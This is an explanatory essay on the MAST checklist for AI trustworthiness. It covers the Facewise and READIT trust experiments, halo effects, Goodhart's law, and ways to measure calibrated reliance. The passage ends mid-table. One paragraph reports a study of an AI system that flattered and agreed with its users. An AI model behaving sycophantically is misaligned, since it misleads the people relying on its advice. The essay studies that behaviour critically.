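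The bubble chart in the High-MAST version suggests how a feature could earn a good rating and still mislead. The chart, one of the features meant to earn a high visualization rating, drew more frequent topics as bigger bubbles. People who tried it in a pilot study thought that a bigger bubble meant a more important topic. That mistake could misdirect an analyst searching for an unusual event hidden among ordinary news. The team explained the bubbles in the training video but did not test whether the analysts had understood.

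Six of the nine criteria showed significant differences, but uncertainty, visualization and customer relevance did not. The averages for customer relevance were 3.18 and 3.17, although the team had added topic and location filters to the High-MAST version specifically to meet that criterion. The designers and the analysts apparently had different ideas about what would help an analyst.

Cohen and colleagues aimed for "excellent" on every criterion and concluded that READIT met its MAST goals. But the analysts rated the High-MAST version about 3.1 on average on the 1-to-4 scale, which is "good", and no criterion averaged more than 3.27.

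The research team also worked out which features went with which kind of trust. The strongest link was between the purpose items and the "About" tab, a page of information about the platform. The model predicted a purpose score 0.68 points higher when an analyst's ratings on the criteria tied to that tab were one standard deviation higher. This estimate depends on 23 people and on the team's votes about which parts of MAST belonged to which kind of trust. Still, it suggests that a description of a system can be among the features most closely tied to trust in it.

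### What a MAST rating measures

Besides comparing versions, Salehi and colleagues found a clear relationship among individuals: people who gave higher MAST ratings also reported more trust. In the Facewise experiment, each extra point on the MAST total went with 0.1 more on the Jian scale and 0.12 more on the Chancey scale.

The usual measure of such a relationship is *R-squared*, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Among the officers, it was 0.31 for the Jian questionnaire and 0.37 for the Chancey questionnaire, so their MAST ratings of Facewise accounted for about a third of the variation in trust. Among the analysts, the figures were 0.58 and 0.61.

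This is the basis for the conclusion that MAST and trust are strongly associated. The published averages imply that only a small part of the association arises because some officers used a better-equipped system, rated it higher and so trusted it more. Among officers who used the *same* version, MAST totals still account for roughly 29% of the variation in Jian scores. These officers had the same screens, algorithm and set of photographs, so the differences were mainly in the officers themselves, and perhaps in how they used the system.

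Of the two questionnaires, Chancey's was more closely related to MAST across all the officers, but it showed no significant difference between the versions.

Two officers who had used the same version of Facewise would typically give MAST totals about six points apart, which is more than the average gap between the versions. Blasch and colleagues hoped that purchasers would use the ratings to compare products, but if a purchaser asked one officer to rate each version, the Low-MAST version would get the higher total about one time in four. Averaging over many raters would fix this. Training might also help, as it did for the reviewers in Marcoci and colleagues' experiments on analysts' reports.

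The two trust scores, perceived benefit, credibility and perceived risk all overlapped heavily. Salehi and colleagues then used *principal component analysis* to examine what these opinions had in common. This method finds the weighted combination of measures that captures as much as possible of how people differ, then a second combination that captures as much as possible of what is left.

The first combination was close to an average of trust, benefit and credibility, with risk counted negatively. Someone who scores high on it thinks well of the system. The second mostly reflected perceived risk, and Salehi and colleagues interpret it as how people weigh risks against benefits. Together, the two accounted for 84% of the variation among the officers and nearly 88% among the analysts.

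MAST totals correlated with the first combination, with an R-squared of 0.41 for Facewise and 0.74 for READIT, but showed no significant relationship with the second. Salehi and colleagues infer that a MAST rating resembles an average of people's other opinions about a system. They consider this mainly a success because MAST captures a broad range of perceptions, but they add that it may miss how people weigh risks against benefits.

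The ratings may instead reflect a *halo effect*, the tendency to let a general impression colour judgements of particular qualities. An officer who liked Facewise may have rated it higher on every criterion, from its sources to its graphics. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items rises and falls together, was 0.91 for the nine ratings, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two criteria. Such consistency is reassuring in a questionnaire about a single attitude, but the checklist's nine criteria are supposed to be different properties, so it suggests that many raters were not judging each one separately.

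Each person gave all the ratings in one sitting, which adds to the difficulty. A rater who was in a good mood, or who tends to give high marks, would have raised both the MAST total and the trust scores. This could happen even though, as Salehi and colleagues point out, the raters had no stake in the result.

General impressions can't fully explain the ratings, though, because the gap between the versions differed across criteria. For Facewise it ranged from 0.37 for sourcing and for change to 1.04 for distinguishing, and the analysts saw no difference in customer relevance. This suggests people were responding partly to particular features. The ratings are best understood as reflecting both what a system displays and how much the rater likes it, rather than its error rate.

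### Did the features deserve the extra trust?

Officers trusted one version of Facewise more than the other, even though both used the same algorithm. That algorithm's accuracy fell from about 95% in training to about 56% on difficult pairs.

Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust is to change a system's real ability and see whether trust changes too. This experiment did roughly the reverse, keeping Facewise's ability to match faces constant while changing other parts of the system. Trust still rose on one questionnaire. If all we want from Facewise is to judge correctly whether two faces match, something other than better answers caused the extra trust.

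But officers at a document desk want more than accuracy, and the High-MAST version also checked documents and warned of high uncertainty. An officer might sensibly find it more helpful, though no more accurate. The questionnaire answers fit that view quite well. The two versions scored similarly on credibility, but the High-MAST version scored higher on perceived benefit and lower on perceived risk. The largest gap was on the distinguishing criterion, under which the designers had put the document checks. Trust in the High-MAST version as an aid to the whole job could therefore have been partly deserved.

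The accuracy figures can't settle this because they cover only face matching, so they wouldn't show any benefit from catching expired documents. The certainty score could have improved the matching only if it was lower when the system was wrong, and the published results don't report whether it was. The small and uncertain gain in accuracy is consistent with the score helping slightly, but it could also be due to chance.

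Even if we knew why trust rose, we wouldn't know whether it moved closer to the right level. Officers' trust averaged 4.62 in one group and 4.18 in the other on a scale from 1 to 7, and there is no way to convert those scores into an error rate. The Low-MAST group may have trusted a useful tool too little, or both groups may have trusted it too much, given that it did little better than chance on the hard pairs.

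The accuracy of the final decisions also doesn't show whether the extra trust was appropriate. If the algorithm got 95% of the easy pairs and 56% of the hard ones right, and half the pairs were hard, it would have scored about 75% on its own, almost the same as the officers achieved with its help. This is a rough guess, since its accuracy on the easy pairs may have differed from its accuracy in training. Officers could reach that figure by accepting nearly everything the system suggested, in which case the extra trust would be harmful. They could also reach it by ignoring the system, if they were about that good themselves, and then the extra trust would make no difference. Or they could correct some of the system's mistakes and add some of their own, in which case the effect of the extra trust would depend on which answers it led them to accept.

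Facewise's design could separate these cases because officers gave their own judgement before seeing the system's answer. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for whether trust was calibrated with performance. They think this analysis may be possible for Facewise. It would be harder for READIT, which offers summaries and charts rather than answers that are plainly right or wrong.

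The researchers also suggest reasons why performance might not have differed even if the features were useful. The face images may have been too similar in kind, and the algorithms in both systems needed more work. These explanations are reasonable for a first experiment, but they also mean that nobody has yet tested MAST's features on a system good enough for users to benefit from relying on it.

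### Trust in a system that nobody could use

The study of the first READIT design is the clearest case of trust without performance. Cohen and colleagues showed 43 people a recorded walk-through, assigning 17 to the High-MAST version and 26 to the Low-MAST version. Viewers of the High-MAST version rated it significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria, all except customer relevance, and reported significantly more trust. The groups did not differ significantly on usability or engagement.

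The team then abandoned the design, partly because no suitable collection of posts existed for the planned analysis and charts, and creating one was beyond the project's scope.

The team made no mistake here. Designers test mock-ups because they are cheap, and this one exposed a bad plan early. But the problem emerged from people's comments and a look at the available resources, while the MAST ratings and the trust questionnaires were favourable. Cohen and colleagues caution designers that such ratings concern a mock-up and not a working prototype. The participants had no answers to check, so their trust could only have come from the description and appearance of the features.

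This matters for anyone who wants to use a checklist when buying software, because buyers often see a recorded demonstration and a list of features before trying the product. At that point they are in much the same position as those 43 people.

### How the conclusion changed

The team released an earlier version of its results as a preprint, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023). In the abstract, they conclude that MAST can help people design and evaluate systems that will "engender high trust perceptions", but caution that higher MAST ratings may not lead to better joint performance by the person and the system.

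The 2024 journal version keeps the reservation and adds that the connection between MAST and appropriate trust or trustworthiness "remains an open question". It also drops the word "high" before "trust perceptions".

The two reservations concern different things. A system could lead people to trust it exactly as much as it deserves without improving their results, for instance because they were already as good at the task as the system. Their results could also improve because they blindly follow an excellent system. A study that finds no improvement in performance therefore hasn't shown that trust was inappropriate, and the 2024 wording doesn't imply that it has.

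Salehi and colleagues compare the situation with intelligence work, where a decision based on a high-quality report can still be poor. The comparison is apt, but it undercuts much of MAST's appeal, which was that standards for good reports would also identify AI systems fit to rely on. If high ratings don't reliably go with good decisions, a buyer needs other evidence that the system is fit for the job.

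Cohen and colleagues are more confident in the January 2025 revision of their paper on the design procedure, where they describe MAST as an effective tool for evaluating trustworthiness in air traffic control, satellite imaging, cyberattack response and face verification. For face verification they cite the Facewise experiment, which supports a claim about perceptions. Blasch co-wrote the papers they cite for the other three. A year earlier, the Facewise team, which included most of the same people as Cohen's group, had described the existing applications of MAST as case studies and said empirical studies to validate it were lacking.

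### Work since 2024

In a later paper, *Multi-Measure Trust Calibration in Expert Interactions with AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Myke Cohen, Mancenido, Grimm and Chiou directly addressed the question that the 2024 study left open. They presented it at the 2024 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Its subtitle names a "multiple cause, multiple (behavioral) indicator model". In such a model, researchers treat something they cannot observe directly, here trust calibration, as the product of several causes and estimate it from several kinds of behaviour. This is better than relying on a questionnaire alone.

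Cohen and colleagues' one-sentence summary is that aspects of the interaction between person and system help explain when and how MAST-inspired features contribute to better decisions in a face-matching task. This is compatible with the earlier finding of no significant difference on average, since the features might help in some interactions and not in others. It is also a much narrower claim than saying that a high MAST rating produces appropriate trust. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect or identify which interactions matter.

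Two other projects apply the work to large language models, which the original tests did not cover. Facewise used a convolutional neural network, a standard design for recognising images. READIT used language models from 2019 and 2020, BERT and PEGASUS, and the team improved some of its output by hand. Neither system could hold a conversation. An analyst today can ask a general-purpose model a question, challenge the answer and request sources, and may get a differently worded reply each time. A MAST rating based on fixed screens and a datasheet covers little of this interaction.

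The Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency (CAOE) at Arizona State University runs one of these projects, MEGAWATT. According to CAOE's *Enhancing AI for Homeland Security*, the project uses MAST to assess ChatGPT's responses when it summarises text, picks out key details or builds timelines. The researchers also want to know whether a few worked examples in the prompt improve the responses, and whether conversation makes people trust the system more.

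Rating the responses themselves brings MAST closer to its original purpose of judging written reports. It also creates a new problem, because a language model can write a confident paragraph with sources, probabilities and alternatives that may be wrong or invented. A rater who checks only that they are present would give it high marks. The project page lists aims and questions but no results.

The other project, AI TEST, also involves Arizona State. The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) is funding it through a university consortium. ARLIS's *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems* says the researchers hope to validate a tool that measures "trustability". Their central idea is *responsivity*, which is how well a system anticipates people's needs, adapts to changing conditions and supports shared goals. They are testing it on MASTOPIA, a simulated intelligence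 task that uses OpenAI's GPT models and data from the same public challenge as READIT's.

Lee, Chiou and colleagues presented the project at a workshop in September 2025, in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*. They argue that research on trust in automation has traditionally treated trust as running one way between a human supervisor and a machine, and has measured it in a single context.

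AI TEST improves on the earlier experiments by recording how people act and communicate as they work with the system, and by measuring how quickly and effectively person and system respond together. ARLIS mentions assessing appropriate trust, but its stated goal is to identify factors that increase the adoption of AI. It hypothesizes that people will trust more responsive systems more, and that this trust will then improve performance. The MAST experiments found no significant sign that greater trust improved performance. ARLIS's page gives hypotheses and plans but no findings, so for now the published evidence on MAST and trust comes almost entirely from Facewise and READIT.

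## How could a checklist make trust more accurate, and how could it only raise it?

Salehi and colleagues describe the reasoning behind MAST as a chain. Designers who work through the nine criteria should produce systems with more transparent and trustworthy outputs. People should then use these systems more and do better work with them. But trust can rise even if the outputs are no better, because a checklist can affect trust in at least three ways:

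- *Improvement*: developers notice a fault while working through the list and fix it. People then trust the system more because they see better results.
- *Information*: the system stays the same, but people learn something true about it from the score or from the documents the checklist requires. They trust good systems more and bad ones less.
- *Impression*: the score and the documents look rigorous, so people trust the system more whatever its answers are like.

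All three raise trust in a good system, so a questionnaire can't show which one was responsible. Testing a bad system would help separate information from impression, because information should lower trust in it while impression should still raise it. The versions of Facewise shared an algorithm, so better matching can't explain the officers' extra trust. But the experiment had no version with a worse algorithm, so it can't separate the effects of information and impression.

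### Fixing what the list exposes

Improvement is the most valuable of the three because it helps even if nobody believes the score. Blasch and colleagues give an example in their scorecard for MIDAT, a tool that helps analysts combine reports from different kinds of sources. MIDAT got mostly "fair" ratings but a "poor" for analysis of alternatives, because it offered no other possibilities when its data were noisy or thin. Blasch and colleagues saw this as a chance for developers and users to discuss what a later version should do. If that version suggested a second explanation when the evidence was weak, analysts would be less likely to settle on a wrong one.

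*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) reports that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked people's trust in automation to its reliability. Among pilots, one prominent factor in trust was whether a system avoided nuisance alerts. A developer who cut false alarms because of a checklist would therefore have a good chance of earning justified trust. The same paper notes that people often start by assuming automation is perfect and lose trust quickly when it makes an error. With a better system, trust might therefore fall less rather than rise, and a questionnaire given only once could miss that.

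None of this can happen unless the list includes the faults that matter and developers fix them instead of just describing them. Blasch and colleagues also warn that transparency can take time and money, complicate the interface and slow the system down. For example, a team that spends a month on datasheets has less time to work on photographs of siblings.

### How much should a high score change a buyer's mind?

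Most buyers can't test every product they consider, but a shared scale at least lets them compare products on the same questions. Blasch and colleagues write that a new user whose scorecard has most of its ratings certified "could reasonably trust that the tool would meet their needs". Whether that trust is reasonable depends on how often unsuitable tools get the same ratings.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a buyer is choosing among 100 systems, 50 of which are trustworthy for the job. The table compares two checklists that each give a high score to 90% of the trustworthy systems. The lax checklist also gives a high score to 80% of the untrustworthy systems, while the strict one does so for 20%. All the numbers are invented.

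| | Lax checklist | Strict checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy systems that score high | 45 | 45 |
| Untrustworthy systems that score high | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that a high scorer is trustworthy | 45 in 85, or 53% | 45 in 55, or 82% |
| Chance that a low scorer is trustworthy | 5 in 15, or 33% | 5 in 45, or 11% |

Before seeing any score, the buyer should put the chance that the system is good at 50%. A high score on the lax checklist raises that chance only to 53%, even though nine out of ten good systems get a high score. If all good systems got one, the chance would still rise only to 56%.

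The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a high score = odds before × (share of trustworthy systems that score high ÷ share of untrustworthy systems that score high)

The ratio in brackets is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, for the lax checklist and 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, for the strict one. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger a high score is as evidence of trustworthiness. At a ratio of 1, untrustworthy systems score high as often as trustworthy ones, so a high score is no evidence at all.

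The chance that a high-scoring system is trustworthy also depends on how many systems are trustworthy to begin with. If 10 of the 100 are, a system that scores high on the strict checklist has only a 33% chance of being trustworthy.

Nine criteria may provide less evidence than they seem to, because several can depend on the same feature. If trustworthy systems passed each criterion 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 80% of the time, and the results were independent, passing all nine would raise the chance that a system is trustworthy from 50% to 74%. If all nine depended on the same feature, the chance would rise only to 53%. Five of Facewise's ratings overlap in this way because they depend on its certainty score.

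Nobody can yet do this calculation for MAST, because its tests don't show how often an untrustworthy system would score high.

Even true information may change what people think of a system more than what they do with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how susceptible people were to the system's advice. A label that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. A checklist could likewise make people's stated trust more accurate without changing their decisions much.

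### When looking rigorous is enough

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, draw on persuasion research to explain why appearing rigorous can be enough to raise trust. People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine information carefully tend to use rules of thumb. They may assume that a system that explains itself must be capable, or that numbers are a sign of intelligence. They may also follow the opinion of an authority, which is why a certificate can persuade people who haven't read what it certifies.

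These rules can be sensible. An expert's endorsement is good evidence if the expert has examined the system properly, and nobody has time to check everything. But a rule can mislead when it doesn't fit the case, for instance when an explanation is clear but the answer is wrong.

Not every badge has this effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes certificates as cues that take little effort to process, but it cites studies in which labels did not affect trust, including a 2024 study of AI certification labels. In an older study, participants may not have known what the label meant. The 2025 paper also mentions a "trust tipping point", an idea from 2020 that labels raise trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness but add nothing above it. If this is right, labels would raise trust most in the less trustworthy systems, where extra trust is most likely to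 do harm.

### Cues that deserve their effect

Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if the system's creators use it truthfully, it reflects something that bears on the system's trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. The last condition is more likely to hold if users can and will examine the cue carefully, or if the rule of thumb they apply to it is sound.

The same cue can justify trust for one person and not for another. Liao and Sundar imagine HealthChecker, an app that suggests diagnoses and lists the symptoms behind each one. A doctor can judge whether those symptoms support the diagnosis. A patient with no medical training may assume the app is good because it gives explanations. A checklist that awards a point for having explanations would treat the two cases alike.

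To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar also recommend *expensive* cues. The idea comes from evolutionary theories of costly signals, in which a signal is reliable because animals or people with less of the advertised quality can't produce it. They consider an accuracy figure easy to provide, since developers can copy it from their own test results. It is harder to provide thorough documentation, a record of successful audits, certification by an established review board, or features that let users customise the system.

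To make trust more accurate, however, a cue must be harder for an untrustworthy system to obtain than for a trustworthy one. An expensive cue may not meet this condition, since a rich company can pay for a customisation menu whether its model is good or bad. A pass in a test that somebody else designed does meet it, because the developer of a bad system would have to improve the system, cheat or get lucky. So although an accuracy figure can be easy to display, how hard it is to earn depends on who chose the test. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could also shut out smaller companies, in which case the lack of a certificate might indicate a small budget rather than a poor system.

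Cohen and colleagues published a feature list for the High-MAST version of READIT with their design procedure. The list shows that a developer can address some of MAST's criteria with little effort.

| Criterion | What a high rating ought to mean | What READIT offered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The summaries are right | An "About" page describing validation and good results on training data, and the full documents for comparison |
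| Analysis of alternatives | The system assesses other plausible results | An option to reorder a chart so that related topics appear together |
| Uncertainty | Users can see how likely a result is to be wrong | Scores for how well words fit a topic and how similar two topics are |
| Change | Users can see whether a result differs from earlier analysis | Information about similar searches by other agencies, possibly matched by document length or number of documents |

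Reordering a chart does not produce a rival theory about who is planning an attack, and a similarity score does not give the chance that a summary is wrong. The analysts still rated this version significantly higher on three of these four criteria.

A developer could add nearly everything in the right-hand column to a system whose summaries were mostly wrong. The exception is access to the full documents, which lets analysts catch bad summaries. Offering that access is riskier for the developer of a bad system than of a good one, so it is a better cue than the rest. But it only helps if analysts have time to read the documents, and much of the reason for having a summariser is to save them that time.

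### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The strict checklist in the Bayes example shows how this could happen. Suppose that at first only careful developers write detailed datasheets, and they also tend to test their systems properly. Only 20% of untrustworthy systems score high, so a high score justifies 82% confidence that a system is trustworthy.

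Then a government announces that it will buy only high-scoring systems. The careless developers hire people to write datasheets, and the share of untrustworthy systems that score high rises to 80%. A high score now justifies only 53% confidence that a system is trustworthy, although no system has become better or worse. Buyers who remember how well the score used to work will trust high-scoring systems too much.

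None of these developers has lied, but some will. Technology and Society's *Humanistic Engineering* (2023), an essay on what is wrong with engineering, reports that Volkswagen hid software in its cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and changed how the cars performed during them. A requirement to describe a system is much easier to cheat than those tests, which measured real exhaust.

Goodhart's law is less of a problem when the easiest way to score well is to do the job well. If an airport required 95% accuracy on new pairs of photographs it had chosen itself, developers who aimed only at the score would mostly have to build better face-matching systems. They might still neglect anything the photographs didn't cover, such as forged documents.

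Self-assessment makes the problem worse. Developers benefit from a high score, and because they know what each feature is supposed to do, they can easily give credit for the intention. They also know the system's faults best, so an honest rating from them could be very informative. Before building the second READIT design, Cohen's team assessed its own mock-ups in a group discussion to make sure that the High-MAST version would be "excellent". The analysts later rated it below that. The team had nothing to sell, so a vendor would have more reason to rate its own system generously.

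Users may discount a developer's rating of its own product if they notice who issued it. In the interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), responsible authorities and personal experience with a system seemed to increase trust most. But a company can create something that looks like an authority. HealthChecker's certificate comes from its maker's internal review board, and Liao and Sundar consider patients' deference to it well founded. Their view seems too generous unless the board can stop a release or publish an unfavourable finding. Some existing schemes require an outside body to do the checking.

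### Equal totals, unequal systems

A total score can hide a fault that should rule a system out. Suppose raters give two face-matching systems the following ratings on the 1-to-4 scale, basing the accuracy rating on measured results rather than on what the screen displays.

| Criterion | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | 4 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 3 |
| Distinguishing | 3 | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | 3 | 3 |
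| Customer relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Logic | 3 | 3 |
| Change | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 1 |
| Visualization | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 27 |

System B makes up for its poor accuracy with a fuller list of sources and better charts, so a buyer who sees only the totals has no reason to prefer System A.

Giving accuracy more weight helps only a little. If accuracy counts double, System A leads by 30 to 28, but System B can tie by gaining one point each for logic and change. A minimum rating for accuracy would rule out System B no matter how good its charts were. The overall target in Cohen and colleagues' procedure would not rule out System B, but the targets for single criteria would if designers treated them as minimums.

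Whether a fault should rule out a system depends on what the system is used for. Blasch and colleagues accepted a 0 for analysis of alternatives in ACT, a tool for live reporting, but note that the same rating could rule out a tool in other contexts.

### Should designers aim for trust at all?

In *Trust is Not a Virtue* (2024), Bolton argues against making trust a design goal. Cohen and colleagues, who describe trustworthiness as a universally accepted design objective, cite him as a dissenting voice. As the title suggests, trust isn't good in itself. A designer who wants a safer checkpoint can aim for fewer wrong matches. It is easier to raise trust, perhaps with a cleaner screen and a certificate, but a designer with that goal may count it as progress when officers accept more of the system's mistakes.

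An essay on engineering in Technology and Society criticises efforts to make people "defer to and 'trust' automation" as part of a habit of treating human concerns as obstacles. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) questions whether designers can build trust into a system and proposes treating trust as something that emerges. On that view, a list of trust-raising features is a poor starting point for designers.

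Over-trust has killed people. Salehi and colleagues recall that during the Iraq war the Patriot missile system's decision aid misidentified allied jets as enemy aircraft. The operators approved the attack, and American and British pilots died. A design that increased the operators' trust would have made them more likely to approve it.

The reply to Bolton is that too little trust also causes deaths and costs money. Salehi and colleagues note that people who see an AI system make errors tend to reject its later recommendations, and that experts are especially likely to do so. The essay in Technology and Society also accepts that people may fail to use automation when they should, because they can't tell why it behaves as it does.

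Radiologists at a hypothetical hospital find 800 of every 1,000 tumours working alone, but would find 900 if they used an AI tool well. If they ignore the tool because they distrust it, they miss 100 tumours they could have found, and the hospital has paid for software that nobody uses. Raising the radiologists' trust is right in this case, and a designer who ignored trust would leave those patients untreated.

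That reply holds only if the hospital knows that the tool is good and that the radiologists under-use it. It can learn both from its own scans, but neither from a MAST rating. How the hospital raises trust also matters. Showing the radiologists how the tool performed on past cases might get them to use it, and so might adding a certificate and some impressive charts. But after a faulty update, only trust based on the tool's results would be likely to fall.

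A buyer who doesn't know which systems are good could adopt every high-scoring system in the Bayes example. With the lax checklist, the buyer gets 45 good systems and 40 bad ones, which is better than adopting none only if a bad system does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. With the strict checklist, the buyer gets 45 good systems and 10 bad ones, which raises that limit to 4.5 times.

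## How can researchers measure whether trust is appropriate?

A trust questionnaire doesn't measure the system's ability, so a higher score can't show whether trust has moved closer to the level that ability justifies. The Facewise results had this problem.

The survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do.

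### What trust questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed the better known of the two questionnaires used in the MAST tests. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines and ended up with 12 statements. To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements and average all 12. According to George Mason University's scale database, the developers tested the words, but it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

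A single score also treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, argue that a person can have both at once, for example by using a system willingly but double-checking its answers. Averaging that person's ratings could put them in the middle of the scale, next to someone with no opinion.

The Chancey questionnaire has no unfavourable items, which matters because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Someone who answers 5 out of 7 to everything scores 5 on a questionnaire with only favourable items. If half the items were unfavourable and reverse-scored, the same person would score 4, the neutral midpoint.

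Mixing the items doesn't remove all bias. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original Jian questionnaire is skewed toward positive ratings. This skew matters less when comparing two groups, since both answer the same questions, than when judging whether trust is too high or too low. Rewriting the items is also risky, because changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it (*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, 2025).

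Even a perfect questionnaire would leave much of people's behaviour unexplained. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, the study behind the Chancey questionnaire, found that a system's false alarms affected whether people acted on its alarms, and that trust helped explain this effect. Missed events affected what people did when the system gave no alarm, but the evidence favoured trust playing no part in that effect.

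### Comparing beliefs with accuracy

The simplest way to bring in the system's ability is to ask people how accurate they think it is:

calibration gap = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

An officer who thinks a program gets 90 answers in 100 right, when it gets 70, has a gap of +20 percentage points. If a colleague guesses 50, her gap is −20 and the average is zero, although both officers are badly wrong. Averaging the sizes of the gaps without their signs gives 20, which better describes how wrong they are.

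According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method is to give one group a reliable system and another group an unreliable one, then check whether the first group trusts its system more. Other researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. Both methods test whether trust is higher when a system is more reliable, which is useful evidence that the trust is warranted, but they don't test whether the level of trust is right. For example, someone who always overestimates a system's reliability by 10 points would still get a perfect correlation.

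Researchers can also ask people to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If an officer gives 50 of a program's answers an 80% chance of being right, about 40 of them should be right. This method comes from research on weather forecasting. Unlike a single estimate of overall accuracy, it can show whether the officer is more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

But people may not act on what they believe, so researchers have to watch what people do to find out whether their reliance is appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

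### Counting the right and wrong answers people follow

Two rates describe the two ways reliance can go wrong:

over-reliance rate = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose an AI system answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 70 right. People use it through a baseline interface or one of two new ones, B and C. Because each question has only two choices, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. All the numbers are invented.

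| | Baseline | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 70 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 30 | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| All answers followed, out of 100 | 60 | 90 | 68 |
| Under-reliance rate | 29% | 7% | 11% |
| Over-reliance rate | 33% | 83% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 70 | 86 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| Readiness to accept (c) | −0.07 | −1.22 | −0.18 |

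Interface B raised reliance from 60 answers to 90, but the number of correct decisions did not change because people followed 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. Interface C raised reliance by only eight answers, but people followed 12 more right answers and four fewer wrong ones. A developer who measured only how often people accepted the advice would choose B.

The number of correct decisions doesn't distinguish B from the baseline, although people behaved very differently with the two. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often confuse how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are.

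People can also make more correct decisions by following a good system more often, without getting better at judging its answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. The paper cautions against taking this as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

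### Separating discrimination from a readiness to say yes

*Signal detection theory* deals with this problem by separately measuring how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how readily they say that a signal is there. Here the signal is a right answer from the AI. Each answer seems more or less sound to the user. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones, so the user has to choose a cut-off and accept every answer above it.

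Users who lower their cut-off for accepting an AI system's answers will accept more right answers and more wrong ones. To accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, they must get better at telling the two apart, which may happen if the interface shows something that differs between them.

The calculation starts with the *hit rate* (H), the share of right answers that the user follows, and the *false alarm rate* (F), the share of wrong answers that the user follows. F is therefore the same as the over-reliance rate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

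d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of 0 means that the user follows right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher d' means that the user is better at telling them apart. A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that the user leans towards rejecting it.

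With the baseline interface, H is 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, and F is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. Applying Z gives 0.57 and −0.43, so d' is 1.00 and c is −0.07. With B, d' falls to 0.50 and c to −1.22, so people accept far more and discriminate less. With C, d' is double the baseline value and c hardly changes, so reliance is more appropriate.

Researchers need a lot of data to estimate these figures precisely. For one user who saw 100 answers through interface C, the margin of error on d' runs from about 1.4 to 2.7, mostly because only 30 of the answers were wrong. If a user follows no wrong answers at all, the formula gives no finite value, because Z of 0% is infinite. Peters and Scharlau handle this by adding 0.5 to the counts. They also use a statistical model that accounts for wrong advice being rarer than right advice.

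### What did the person think before seeing the advice?

The baseline users could have reached their d' of 1.00 without judging the AI's answers at all. Someone who never looks at the advice and gets 70% of the questions right would agree with about 49 of the AI's 70 right answers and 9 of its 30 wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 1.05.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They ignore every case in which the first answer already agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgement. Two measures cover the remaining cases:

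relative AI reliance = times a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

To apply them to the three interfaces, suppose that people working alone get 70 of the 100 questions right: 45 of the 70 that the AI gets right, and 25 of the 30 that it gets wrong. They then disagree with the AI on 50 questions. They should switch to the AI's answer on 25 of these and keep their own on the other 25. Suppose too that nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

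| | Baseline | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
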